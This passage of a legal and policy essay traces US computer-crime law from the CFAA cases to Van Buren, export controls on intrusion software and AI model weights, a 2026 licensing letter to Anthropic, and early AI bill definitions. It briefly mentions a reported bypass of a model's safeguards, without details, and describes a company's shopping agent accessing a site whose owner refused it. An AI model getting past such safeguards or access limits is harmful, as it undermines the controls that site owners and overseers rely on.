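David Nosal left the executive search firm Korn/Ferry and planned to start a competitor. He persuaded colleagues who still worked there to log in with their own passwords and send him names and contact details from a confidential database. Company policy allowed employees to use the database only for company business. Prosecutors charged him with 20 counts, including trade secret theft, conspiracy and helping his colleagues exceed their authorized access.

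In 2012 the full Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of the counts that depended on the company's policy. Judge Alex Kozinski wrote that the government's reading would turn workers who played games or read the news on office computers into criminals. When the government promised not to prosecute minor violations, Kozinski answered that people should not have to live at the mercy of their local prosecutor, and that "ubiquitous, seldom-prosecuted crimes invite arbitrary and discriminatory enforcement."

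A jury still convicted Nosal on other counts in 2013. Some of these concerned access after Korn/Ferry had cancelled his associates' logins, when they used the password of an assistant who still worked there. The Ninth Circuit upheld the convictions in 2016. Courts have long used trade secret and contract law to deal with employees who leave with a client list. Nothing in the case suggests that prosecutors had a political motive.

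The Fourth and Second Circuits later followed the 2012 decision, relying partly on the rule of lenity, but other appeals courts disagreed. For several years, an employee who misused a work database could be committing a federal crime in Florida but not in California.

### Swartz and Aaron's Law

Aaron Swartz, an activist for open access to information, used the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) network in late 2010 and early 2011 to download several million academic articles from JSTOR, a subscription archive. Visitors could use the campus network, and anyone on it could read JSTOR. But JSTOR's terms forbade bulk downloading. When JSTOR and MIT blocked his computer, he changed its identifying details and eventually hid a laptop in a wiring closet.

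Prosecutors charged Aaron Swartz with wire fraud and CFAA offences. In September 2012 they added nine more felony counts, and he then faced up to 50 years in prison and $1 million in fines, according to *CFAA Cases*, a page by the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers. His lawyer, Elliot Peters, said the government had offered four or six months in prison if Swartz pleaded guilty to 13 felonies, and had said it would seek seven years if he went to trial. JSTOR had told prosecutors that it did not want to press charges. Swartz killed himself in January 2013, and the government dropped the case.

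Although using JSTOR was routine, Swartz evaded repeated blocks, so even a fairly narrow statute might have covered some of what he did. Of these cases, his has the most evidence that a defendant's views mattered, though the evidence is mixed. The Huffington Post reported in 2013 that a Justice Department official had told congressional staff that Swartz's *Guerilla Open Access Manifesto*, which urged people to copy and share academic papers, had played a role in the prosecution. But prosecutors could legitimately use the manifesto to show that he meant to distribute the articles. MIT's review, led by Harold Abelson, recorded the lead prosecutor's complaint that Swartz's online campaign for support after his indictment had made the case harder to resolve. That comes closer to penalising speech, but it concerns how prosecutors handled the case, not why they began it. No court considered a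 selective prosecution claim.

Aaron Swartz's death led to Aaron's Law, a bill that Representative Zoe Lofgren and Senator Ron Wyden introduced in 2013 and reintroduced with bipartisan support in 2015. It would have deleted the phrase "exceeds authorized access" and defined access without authorization as knowingly getting past a technical or physical barrier to obtain information. Neither version got a committee vote.

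Aaron's Law failed partly because the Justice Department wanted to keep its power to prosecute insiders, such as police officers who looked people up in official databases for private reasons. The bill would have put many of them beyond the CFAA. In 2015 the Obama administration instead proposed defining "exceeds authorized access" to include access for improper purposes, with limits that would have excluded trivial cases. Congress passed neither proposal, so the disputed wording stayed.

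Mayer searched the hearing record and found no witness who criticized the CFAA's scope before 2011, when Congress had already been expanding the law for 25 years. This fits Stuntz's account of why criminal laws keep getting broader.

### Auernheimer

In June 2010, AT&T's website displayed an iPad owner's email address to anyone who visited a web address containing the serial number of that iPad's SIM card. Daniel Spitler wrote a program that guessed the numbers and collected about 114,000 email addresses. Andrew Auernheimer, who had helped him, gave the list to the news site Gawker.

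Federal prosecutors in New Jersey charged Auernheimer with identity fraud and conspiracy to violate the CFAA. They made the conspiracy a felony by arguing that the same conduct also broke New Jersey's computer crime law. A jury convicted him, and in 2013 a judge sentenced him to 41 months in prison. The Third Circuit reversed the convictions in 2014 because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong state. Auernheimer had been in Arkansas, Spitler in California, and the servers in Texas and Georgia. The judges did not decide whether the access was unauthorized, but they noted in a footnote that the program had apparently never got past a password or other technical barrier.

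Every browser requests web pages from public servers, but few people guess thousands of serial numbers and give the results to a reporter. Auernheimer was a notorious internet troll, and some of his supporters thought the sentence punished him for that. The evidence for this is weak, because prosecutors also charged Spitler, and his lighter sentence of probation could easily reflect his guilty plea.

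### What the litigation data show

These cases are famous because they were unusual. Mayer, a lawyer and computer scientist, wanted to know what ordinary CFAA litigation looked like. He searched two legal databases for filings from 2012, added cases from Justice Department announcements, and read about 600 documents. His final dataset contained 325 civil pleadings and 106 criminal charging documents, which named 133 defendants.

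| | Civil pleadings (325) | Criminal defendants (133) |
|---|---|---|
| Defendant was an employee, consultant or contractor | 50% | 48% |
| No substantial relationship between the parties | 5% | 31% |
| Alleged misappropriation of information | 52% | 62% |
| Alleged use of another person's account | 12% | 35% |
| Alleged circumvention of a technical barrier | 30% | 51% |

The number of civil CFAA opinions from federal district courts rose more than tenfold between 2002 and 2012. Mayer thought this was due more to a change in lawyers' strategy than in hackers' behaviour, although he admitted that hacking had increased too. Nearly three quarters of the civil claims came from business disputes. When plaintiffs alleged that someone had got past a technical barrier, the method was usually a stolen password.

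Criminal cases were closer to what Congress intended, but only about half alleged that the defendant had bypassed a technical barrier. Mayer describes low-level government employees who mishandled data as the most common pattern, but his figures show only 21 such defendants with valid logins, about 16% of the total. Twelve of the 21 worked in law enforcement.

According to the Justice Department statistics that Mayer used for longer trends, prosecutions rose from the late 1990s and levelled off in the mid-2000s. About a quarter ended without a conviction, and most convicted defendants received no prison sentence. Those who did go to prison served much longer terms than defendants imprisoned in the 1990s.

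Mayer found that prosecutors rarely charged ordinary consumers, journalists or security researchers. If the broadest reading made even ten million people offenders, 133 defendants would be about one in 75,000, and many of the 133 had done much worse than break a website's terms. Prosecutors clearly had a great many people to choose from. The data cannot show whether they ever charged someone for his views, because they include only people who were charged and have no category for politics or speech.

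The study has other limits. It covers a single year, its keyword searches miss some filings, and Mayer sorted the cases into categories that he says lack clear boundaries. He also disclosed that he had taken part in the Auernheimer and Swartz litigation. Still, he published his data and reported results that did not suit the critics, including the apparent restraint in sentencing.

### Fear without prosecutions

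Security researchers look for flaws in other people's systems, often without permission, so they have more reason than most people to worry about what "authorization" means.

A working group convened by the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration surveyed 414 researchers for *Vulnerability Disclosure Attitudes and Actions* (2016). Sixty percent said the threat of legal action might stop them working with a company to disclose a flaw. The group recruited volunteers online, and researchers who worried about legal action may have been more likely to respond. The survey asked about legal action in general, including copyright and contract claims, rather than the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act alone. Respondents described what might deter them, not research they had actually abandoned.

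The Center for Democracy & Technology interviewed 20 researchers for *Taking the Pulse of Hacking* (2018). Interviews can explain how researchers weigh the CFAA and copyright law when they choose projects, but 20 people are too few to show how common the fear is. Both studies predate the legal changes of 2021 and 2022, so they don't show whether researchers still feel the same way.

Researchers had some concrete reasons for concern, many involving private companies. By Mayer's account, Sony used computer crime law to stop a young researcher from examining its PlayStation 3, and the Boston transit authority stopped MIT students from presenting flaws in its fare system. A telecommunications firm threatened reporters who had found its customers' data on the open internet.

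A group of academics and a news publisher sued in 2016 because they feared prosecution under the CFAA, in the case that became *Sandvig v. Barr*. The academics wanted to create fictitious profiles on job websites to test for race and sex discrimination, which the sites' terms prohibited. Housing investigators have long used fictitious applicants in much the same way. No one had investigated the plaintiffs, and the government argued that they faced no real threat. In 2018 Judge John Bates nevertheless allowed a First Amendment claim to proceed, partly because the Justice Department had not ruled out prosecuting them. In 2020 he dismissed the case as moot, holding that the planned research would not violate the CFAA. The plaintiffs got the interpretation they wanted, but other courts did not have to follow it.

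### Van Buren

The Supreme Court took up the disagreement in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had asked a local man for money. The man recorded him and went to the authorities. As a test, the FBI had the man offer Van Buren about $5,000 to look up a woman's licence plate, supposedly to find out whether she was an undercover officer. Van Buren ran the search with his own valid login, although department policy allowed searches only for law enforcement purposes. A jury convicted him under the CFAA, and a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison. His conduct was corrupt, and it fit one of the more common patterns in Mayer's data. The FBI targeted him after a specific complaint, and nothing suggests that his views were a factor.

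Both sides focused on the word "so" in the phrase "not entitled so to obtain". In its brief, the Department of Justice (2020) argued that the definition unambiguously covered a search of a restricted police database for personal profit. On this reading, "so" refers to the particular circumstances, and Van Buren was not entitled to obtain the information in return for a bribe.

Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for six justices, read "so" as referring to the only manner of obtaining information that the sentence has already described, which is using a computer that one has permission to access. The question is therefore whether a person may get the information by computer, whatever his reason for wanting it. Mann's *Diverse six-justice majority rejects broad reading of computer-fraud law* illustrates the word's effect with someone who is entitled to read a paper file down the hall but not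 to open the same file on a computer. Opening it on the computer would be an offence, because that person is not entitled "so" to obtain it.

Barrett also thought her reading made the two halves of the offence consistent, because both would depend on whether someone can enter, either the computer system itself or a particular area within it. She called this a "gates-up-or-down" inquiry. The government had accepted that a bad purpose does not make access "without authorization", but it could not explain why purpose should matter only for information inside the computer. On its reading, an employee could lawfully open a folder for work and commit a crime by opening the same folder for a private reason. The statute's history also supported her reading, since the 1984 text had expressly covered purposes "to which such authorization does not extend", and Congress removed those words in 1986.

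Barrett considered the consequences last. If breaking a computer-use policy were a crime, "millions of otherwise law-abiding citizens" would be criminals, including people who sent personal emails from work. The government suggested that other terms in the statute might protect them, but did not commit to any such limit. Its charging policy did not convince Barrett, because it said only that prosecution "may not be warranted" when someone had merely broken a contract or terms of service, and did not prohibit such prosecutions. The statute's intent requirement would not help either, because people who check sports scores at work usually do so intentionally.

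Justice Clarence Thomas, with Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Samuel Alito, dissented. He started from property law, where permission often depends on purpose. The ABA Journal's *Supreme Court takes a byte out of computer crime law* repeats his example of a valet, who may park a customer's car but may not take it for a joyride. Thomas argued that whether people are "entitled" to something normally depends on the circumstances. He answered the concern about making millions of people criminals by noting that "much of the Federal Code criminalizes common activity", as Reason (2021) reported, and gave examples such as taking a grain of sand from the National Mall. He admitted that the result was uncomfortable but thought that only Congress could change it.

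Thomas's reading of "entitled" is natural, and the valet example is good. His reply about breadth is less reassuring, because other overbroad laws don't protect people from this one. But he raises a fair question about whether judges should narrow a statute because it covers too many people. Barrett avoided that question by calling the consequences "extra icing on a cake already frosted".

The decision left a large question open. In a footnote, the majority declined to say whether only technical barriers can limit access under the Act, or whether contracts and policies can too. The Heritage Foundation's *High Court Got It Right in Van Buren v. U.S* (2021) concluded that nobody need now fear prosecution merely for breaking terms of service, which goes a little further than the opinion. A rule against lying on a dating profile restricts how people use a site they may enter. But a site could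 rewrite the rule to deny entry to anyone who lies, and the footnote leaves the effect of such a rule undecided. Kerr (2021), in *The Supreme Court Reins In the CFAA in Van Buren*, called the decision a major victory for narrow readings and said it answered a lot, though not everything.

### The 2022 charging policy

In May 2022 the Justice Department replaced the policy that Barrett had criticised. The new policy told federal prosecutors to decline cases against good-faith security research, which it defined as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw. The researcher must try to avoid harm and use the results mainly to make that kind of device or service safer. Looking for flaws to extort the owners of the affected systems does not qualify. The department also said it would not charge people merely for embellishing a dating profile, using a pseudonym on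 a site that forbids it, or checking sports scores at work. Prosecutors must consult the department's computer crime specialists before bringing any CFAA charge.

This was a real improvement, and close to what Mayer had proposed in 2016. He wrote that officials already denied any interest in such cases and could ease concern by making that position formal. Aaron's Law had already failed twice in Congress, but the change took effect at once.

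But the policy gives defendants no enforceable rights. If a prosecutor ignores it, the researcher can complain to the department but cannot ordinarily have the charge dismissed on that ground. A later attorney general can withdraw the policy without a vote. Prosecutors generally have five years to bring a federal charge, so research that the department tolerates today could lead to an indictment under later leadership. The defendant could then argue that the government had misled him, but that defence is harder to win than one based on an exemption in the statute.

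The Justice Department's policy on good-faith security research covers only federal charges. Every state has its own computer crime law, and state prosecutors can still bring charges under it. The policy also does not prevent private lawsuits, which have caused much of the trouble for researchers. The department decides what counts as good faith, even when the researcher has been paid or has embarrassed a government contractor. A statutory safe harbour could bind both federal prosecutors and private plaintiffs, and a judge would decide whether the researcher had met its conditions.

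### Scraping and AI agents

Since *Van Buren*, many of the hardest CFAA disputes have been civil cases about automated access to websites. In 2017 LinkedIn ordered hiQ, a data analytics company, to stop scraping public profiles, or copying them with a program. After the Supreme Court told it to reconsider the case in light of *Van Buren*, the Ninth Circuit ruled for hiQ again in 2022. It reasoned that scraping a page anyone can read without logging in is probably not access without authorization, because nothing restricts access to the page. LinkedIn later won on the ground that hiQ had broken its user agreement. Website owners could therefore still sue for breach of contract after the court narrowed the CFAA, but a breach of contract, unlike a CFAA crime, carries no prison sentence.

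The CFAA applies differently to pages behind a login. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), users had given a small company permission to collect material from their Facebook accounts, but Facebook sent the company a letter telling it to stop. The Ninth Circuit held that the company violated the CFAA when it continued, despite its users' permission. Under that decision, a website owner that has tolerated a visitor can make further visits illegal by sending one letter, and it can choose not to send letters to competitors it likes better. A private company therefore has much the same choice of targets as a prosecutor enforcing a broad statute.

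Amazon relied on the same rule against Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop for its user. When a user asks it to find something on Amazon, the assistant takes screenshots of the browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions for navigating the site. Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity that it would not authorize Perplexity's AI products to use the Amazon store. Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string, a label that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026).

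Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the CFAA and California's counterpart to it. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) recounts Perplexity's response that Amazon wanted to suppress a competing product that undermined its advertising. On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney followed *Power Ventures* and found "strong evidence" of a violation. She ordered Perplexity to keep its agents off Amazon's systems and to destroy the Amazon data they had obtained. The Ninth Circuit suspended the order during the appeal.

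On August 4, 2026, a Ninth Circuit panel vacated the injunction and sent the case back. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes this as the first federal appeals court ruling on how the CFAA applies to AI agents. The panel held that the user accesses Amazon with the assistant's help, so Perplexity probably does not. It stressed that the assistant "cannot operate wholly independently", according to the extract in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026). The panel therefore did not need to decide whether Amazon's refusal outweighed the users' consent. Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026) note that the ruling also covers the California law.

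Earlier decisions had narrowed the words about authorization, and this one narrowed "access", which Congress had also left undefined. The ruling protects companies that make tools and fits how people normally think about browsers. But Perplexity's servers determine the steps the assistant takes, so Amazon had a reasonable argument that Perplexity does more than a browser maker. Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to restore the injunction, calling the assistant "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that the court left the panel's ruling in place on September 10.

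Perplexity can therefore let its users shop on Amazon while the lawsuit continues. The ruling concerned only whether Amazon was likely to win, and it binds courts only in the western states of the Ninth Circuit. It may offer less protection to the developer of an agent that logs in and acts for days without instructions, because the panel relied on the fact that the user was directing the agent.

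Users themselves may be more exposed. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) states in its title that a user's agent cannot violate the hacking law, "But You Might." If the shopper is the one who accesses Amazon, and Amazon's terms forbid shopping by agent, the shopper's liability could depend on whether a contract can make access unauthorized, which *Van Buren* left open. If it can, millions of ordinary customers could again fall within the statute. The 2022 policy makes federal charges against them very unlikely, but it would not stop Amazon from suing a customer who caused it a large enough loss.

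## Export controls on "intrusion software" and AI model weights, 2013 to 2026

In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 41 states that keep common lists of arms and of goods with both civilian and military uses, added hacking tools to its lists. It was responding to companies such as Hacking Team and Gamma, which sold governments software for secretly taking over a phone or computer. Some of those governments used it against journalists and dissidents. Members change the lists by consensus each December, and each state then writes the changes into its own rules. To carry out the 2013 addition, the Commerce Department, which had taken over most encryption controls in 1996, proposed requiring export licenses for hacking tools in 2015.

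### The definition, element by element

The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set out the agreed definition in the Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015). A program counts as "intrusion software" if it meets two conditions:

- Someone specially designed or modified it to avoid detection by a device's monitoring tools, such as antivirus software, or to defeat its "protective countermeasures".
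- It extracts data, changes data, or alters the normal path of a program so that the device runs instructions from outside.

Protective countermeasures are techniques for running code safely. Sandboxing, for example, isolates a program from the rest of the machine. Another technique places parts of a program at unpredictable memory addresses, so attackers struggle to find them.

The first condition excludes ordinary software such as a word processor, which changes data but is not designed to escape a sandbox. It does not separate attackers from defenders, because modern systems have these countermeasures switched on and an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) usually has to defeat them to work. The second condition closely matches what exploits do. A researcher who demonstrates a flaw by making someone else's program open the calculator can meet both conditions.

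The drafters excluded debuggers, reverse engineering tools, copy-protection software and a few other products by name. But the definition did not depend on whether the device's owner had consented. Companies hire penetration testers to break into their networks and find weak points, and these testers use much the same techniques as spies.

Wassenaar controlled systems and programs that someone had built specifically to generate or deliver intrusion software, or for the "operation" of such software or "communication with" it. It also controlled the technology required to develop intrusion software, but not intrusion software itself. The control on systems and software fit the consoles that surveillance vendors sold, but BIS acknowledged that it also covered penetration-testing products. Because "technology" in export law includes information, the control on technology covered unpublished research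 on how to exploit a flaw, which a manufacturer often needs to fix the flaw.

The export regulations do not cover published information. A researcher could therefore post the details of a flaw publicly, where criminals could read them, but might need a licence to send them privately to a foreign manufacturer.

### The 2015 proposal and its withdrawal

On May 20, 2015, BIS proposed to require a licence to export these items to every country except Canada, with almost no exceptions. As with encryption, describing the technology to a foreign colleague inside the United States could count as an export. BIS would favour applications for sales to American subsidiaries and some allied buyers. It would normally refuse a licence for anything that had or supported a rootkit, which hides an intruder's presence, or a zero-day exploit, which uses a flaw the manufacturer has not yet had a chance to fix.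 Defenders, however, have the most to gain from learning about zero-day flaws early.

BIS admitted that it did not know what effect the rule would have, and asked companies whether it would harm legitimate vulnerability research. It was not required to invite comments, because the usual duty to do so does not apply to military and foreign affairs functions. The comment period lasted two months. The online docket shows 264 comments, though BIS later wrote that there were almost 300.

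BIS summarised the comments on its proposal in *Information Security Controls* (2021), published in the Federal Register. Many commenters said that the control entries were too broad and inaccurately described the products they were meant to cover. Others objected to the licensing burden on legitimate business, or warned that the control on technology could cripple research. Members of Congress, academics and civil society groups also raised concerns. The government dropped the proposal and went back to Wassenaar in 2016 and 2017 to renegotiate the wording, which all 41 member states shared.

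### What changed in 2017 and 2021

The definition of intrusion software stayed the same. In December 2017 the members instead narrowed the controls that relied on it:

- They replaced "operation" and "communication with" by "command and control", a narrower description of what an attacker's console does.
- They exempted technology that people exchange for vulnerability disclosure or cyber incident response.
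- They exempted software that only delivers basic updates with the permission of the system's owner or administrator.

Vulnerability disclosure means identifying or reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them, so that they can fix it. The exemption therefore depends on the recipient and the purpose. Sending a description of a flaw to the manufacturer is exempt, but sending the same description to a broker who resells exploits may require a licence.

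BIS issued a US version in October 2021, which took effect on March 7, 2022, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls on Cybersecurity Items Revised*. The US version's licence exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, lets exporters who meet its conditions ship without applying for a licence.

| Recipient | Can the exporter use the exception? |
|---|---|
| Anyone in the most heavily restricted countries, such as Iran and Cuba | No |
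| A government body in a wider group of countries of concern | No, apart from limited exceptions for Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan |
| A private recipient in China, Russia and some other countries | Only for disclosure or incident response, or, for intrusion tools, if it is a bank, insurer, medical institution or US subsidiary |
| Most other recipients | Yes |

Exporters always lose the exception if they know or have reason to know that someone will use the item on a computer system without authorization from its owner, operator or administrator. The 2013 definition did not distinguish between authorized and unauthorized use. A penetration tester has the owner's permission, but police who hack a suspect's phone do not, so a spyware vendor could rarely rely on the exception, even for a sale to a friendly government.

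The rule still covers penetration-testing platforms and unpublished exploit research shared for purposes other than repair. The 2017 exemption for disclosure and incident response covers information but not working tools, so a company will often need a licence to send a tool to a government incident team in a country of concern, even during an attack.

The law firm DLA Piper complained in *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) that the exception was so "highly fact-specific" that it would help with few exports. BIS, by contrast, estimated that 1,010 shipments of newly listed items a year would qualify and only 50 would need a licence. It predicted 170 new applications a year, including 120 for items already on the list, at a total paperwork cost of $2,520.

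That figure is not very informative, because BIS had no export data for the new items and extrapolated from all US exports of telecommunications, computer and information services. BIS also counted no cost for using the exception because it requires no form, but exporters must first find out where the recipient is, whether it acts for a government and what it will do with the tool. BIS amended the exception again in May 2022 in response to comments (KPMG, *U.S. final rule, information security controls of cybersecurity items*, 2022).

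### The 2025 control on model weights

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of it concerned exports of advanced chips, but it also created an entry, 4E091, for the weights of some AI models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy of the model. The entry covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and excluded weights the developer had published.

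The control on model weights was much easier to apply than the definition of intrusion software, because a developer can estimate its training compute from its own records and knows whether it has released the weights. Very few companies had trained a model large enough to be covered.

| | Intrusion software, 2015 proposal | Model weights, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Test | What a program does and what someone designed it to do | Amount of training compute |
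| Likely exporters | Security companies, researchers and their customers | A few AI developers |
| Published material | Outside the control | Outside the control |
| Who could change the wording | 41 states, by consensus | The US government alone |
| Deadline for comments | Before any duty applied | The day compliance began |

The compute test measured a model's size and training rather than the danger it posed, so it would have controlled a large model but missed a smaller, more dangerous one that was good at finding software flaws. The exclusion for published weights kept the government out of the disputes over publication that it had faced with encryption, but it also exempted the models that foreign governments could get most easily. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they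 publish them.

Under the rule, BIS would also presume that some cloud computing services for Chinese customers led to an unauthorized export of a controlled model, according to the National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster*. A cloud provider could therefore need a licence because of a model its customer might train.

On May 13, 2025, two days before compliance was due to begin, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule. Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) reported that BIS had told its officials not to enforce the rule and had promised a formal notice. During the 18 months BIS took to issue that notice, the entry for model weights stayed in the regulations, and companies relied on an official promise not to enforce it, as encryption researchers had after Bernstein's case.

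### The 2026 letter to Anthropic

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could access two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, describes this as an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a named company immediately and without public comment. He says it was the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

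Using a model over the internet is probably not an export. The user sends a question and receives an answer, while the weights stay on the company's servers. BIS had issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export unless technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that these opinions were still on the BIS website. A bill pending in Congress would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought BIS lacked that power.

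The government could answer that a rival can send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the replies, a technique called distillation. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this to reconstructing source code from compiled software, which a skilled engineer can partly do. Even so, the regulations do not treat giving compiled software to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. The essay also notes that the letter cited a regulation on military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia, China and Venezuela but restricted nearly all foreigners.

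An "is informed" letter binds only the company that receives it, so it is selective by design. It is harder to say whether the Commerce Department was punishing Anthropic. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner had shown how to get past Fable's safeguards, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method exposed a few minor flaws that other public models could also find. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models, and the defense secretary, whose department was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, celebrated the order.

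Some evidence also suggests that the motive was not purely political. Around the time Fable returned, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 Sol model to only about 20 organisations that the White House had approved, according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, said he could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security.

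Digital Journal's *US govt lifts restrictions on powerful AI models, Anthropic says* (2026) reported that the government had lifted the restrictions by July 1. The Commerce Department's AI laboratory had tested a new safety filter for Fable.

### What replaced the control on weights

In November 2026, BIS formally deleted the entry for model weights without creating a new one. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which made the change, states that the AI Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced". It also extends controls on chips to data centres abroad that rent large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China and other countries under US arms embargoes.

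This control also has a numerical threshold, 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. BIS exempted the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use. The rule limits who can train a powerful model, but not where an American developer may send one. Officials can still restrict this by writing to individual companies. According to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), the administration also has a framework for reviewing frontier models, but had not published it by mid-October, so outsiders did not know which models it covered.

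### Comments compared with lawsuits

The intrusion software episode is good evidence that public comment can repair a bad definition. BIS cited the comments as a reason for abandoning its 2015 proposal, and the 2017 exemptions addressed the main complaints about research. No American was prosecuted or had to apply for a licence under the 2015 text. Commenting also costs far less than suing, which matters to researchers without lawyers.

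The process was not much quicker than litigation, however, taking almost seven years from the proposal to a rule in force. Daniel Bernstein waited seven and a half years from his first letter to the State Department until the rule of January 2000 let him publish his code online. But he was under the restrictions he was fighting all that time, whereas security researchers were not subject to the proposed ones while they waited. A drawback of the delay was that surveillance vendors also escaped the new control, although BIS believed that encryption rules already covered most of the products.

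Much of the delay arose because BIS asked for comments only after the United States had agreed to the text abroad. If BIS had consulted penetration testers before December 2013, it could have proposed the same exemptions without persuading 40 other governments to reopen a settled text.

Comments also help only when officials choose to wait for them. BIS set the comment deadline for the AI Diffusion Rule on May 15, 2025, the same day compliance was to begin (Faegre Drinker, *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework*, 2025). Industry and allied governments protested anyway, but BIS withdrew the rule only under a new administration.

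There was no comment period in the Anthropic case. AI Village's *On Fable and Export Controls* describes an open letter of June 14 in which security researchers asked for a more transparent process. On June 23, another company sued. Negotiation ended the restrictions a week later, before any court had ruled on whether access is an export. This was faster than a comment period or litigation, but it left BIS free to send another developer the same letter it had sent Anthropic.

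The November 2026 rule took effect on the day it was published, and comments are open until January 19, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centre operators who think the threshold is wrong must therefore comply with it while they seek a change.

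## The first AI bills and their definitions, 2021 to 2024

Export controls apply only to what leaves the country or reaches a foreigner. The first general AI laws had no such limit, so their drafters needed a definition of artificial intelligence that would work for ordinary domestic business. Most borrowed from the definition adopted in 2019 by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Adams, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) traces the wording of the EU's AI Act, Colorado's 2024 act and California's Senate Bill 1047 back to that definition. The paper also finds that drafters often copy a definition whole and may lose the companion terms that had limited its scope.

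The current OECD definition covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Both a spam filter and the largest chatbot fit this definition, so each law needed a further condition. The EU and Colorado based theirs mainly on what people use a system for, while California used the size of the model.

Four cases show the difference. The first is a spreadsheet formula that an employer uses to rank job applicants by test score and reject those below a cut-off. The second is the spam filter on the employer's recruiting inbox, which learned from messages people had labelled. The third is an open model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download, that the employer fine-tuned (trained further) on its own hiring records for a few thousand dollars and uses to score applications. The fourth is the original frontier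 model, before fine-tuning, which another company trained with 2 × 10^26 operations for $200 million.

### The EU's "AI system"

The European Commission's 2021 proposal defined an AI system partly as software that used a technique from an attached list, which the Commission could amend later. The list included machine learning, logic-based methods, statistical approaches, and search and optimisation methods. Developers could check the list fairly easily, but the statistical entry covered a great deal of ordinary software. A formula that weights test scores by regression uses a statistical approach, and even a plain average arguably does.

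Most of this software would have been subject to almost no requirements, because the demanding ones applied only to high-risk uses. But recruitment was one of those uses, so a company selling the ranking spreadsheet could have needed a risk management system, technical documentation, logs and human oversight.

The final text of 2024 dropped the list and followed the OECD's definition. An AI system must operate with some autonomy and infer how to generate its outputs. It "may" adapt after deployment but doesn't have to, so whether a system qualifies depends mostly on whether it "infers". An introductory recital adds that the definition should not cover systems that only follow rules written by people, which excludes the employer's spreadsheet formula.

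In February 2025 the Commission published non-binding guidelines on the definition. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the text means. The guidelines exclude ordinary spreadsheet software as basic data processing and give a trained spam filter as an example of an AI system. They also seem to exclude some uses of linear and logistic regression, while accepting that these methods can infer, which is hard to reconcile with the text. If the guidelines are right, an employer that ranks applicants by regression could have far lighter duties than one that uses a neural network, although the applicants face much the same risk.

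The spam filter is therefore an AI system with almost no duties, since nobody intends it to choose among applicants. The fine-tuned model is high-risk because it scores applicants, and the employer probably counts as its provider. The frontier model comes under separate rules for general-purpose models. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) quotes the definition of that category, which depends on "significant generality" and the ability to do many distinct tasks competently.

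### Colorado's "high-risk" systems

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) was meant to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which it defined as unlawful treatment or impact that disfavours people because of their race, sex, age, disability or another protected trait. An AI system was high-risk if it made, or was a "substantial factor" in making, a consequential decision. Consequential decisions included those about jobs, loans, housing, insurance, education, health care, legal services and essential government services.

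A factor was substantial if an AI system had generated it, it assisted in making the decision, and it was "capable of altering the outcome", whether or not it did so. A recruiter who read an AI summary of an application before deciding on it had probably used a high-risk system, even if she would have made the same decision without the summary.

The act then listed 18 excluded technologies, including calculators, spell-checking, spam filters and spreadsheets. But the exclusion did not apply if the technology made, or was a substantial factor in making, a consequential decision. A system had to meet that same condition to be high-risk, so the list removed nothing from the high-risk category. It may have widened the act, because a court could have inferred from it that a spreadsheet can be an AI system. A separate exclusion, for systems intended to perform "a narrow procedural task", did have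 some effect.

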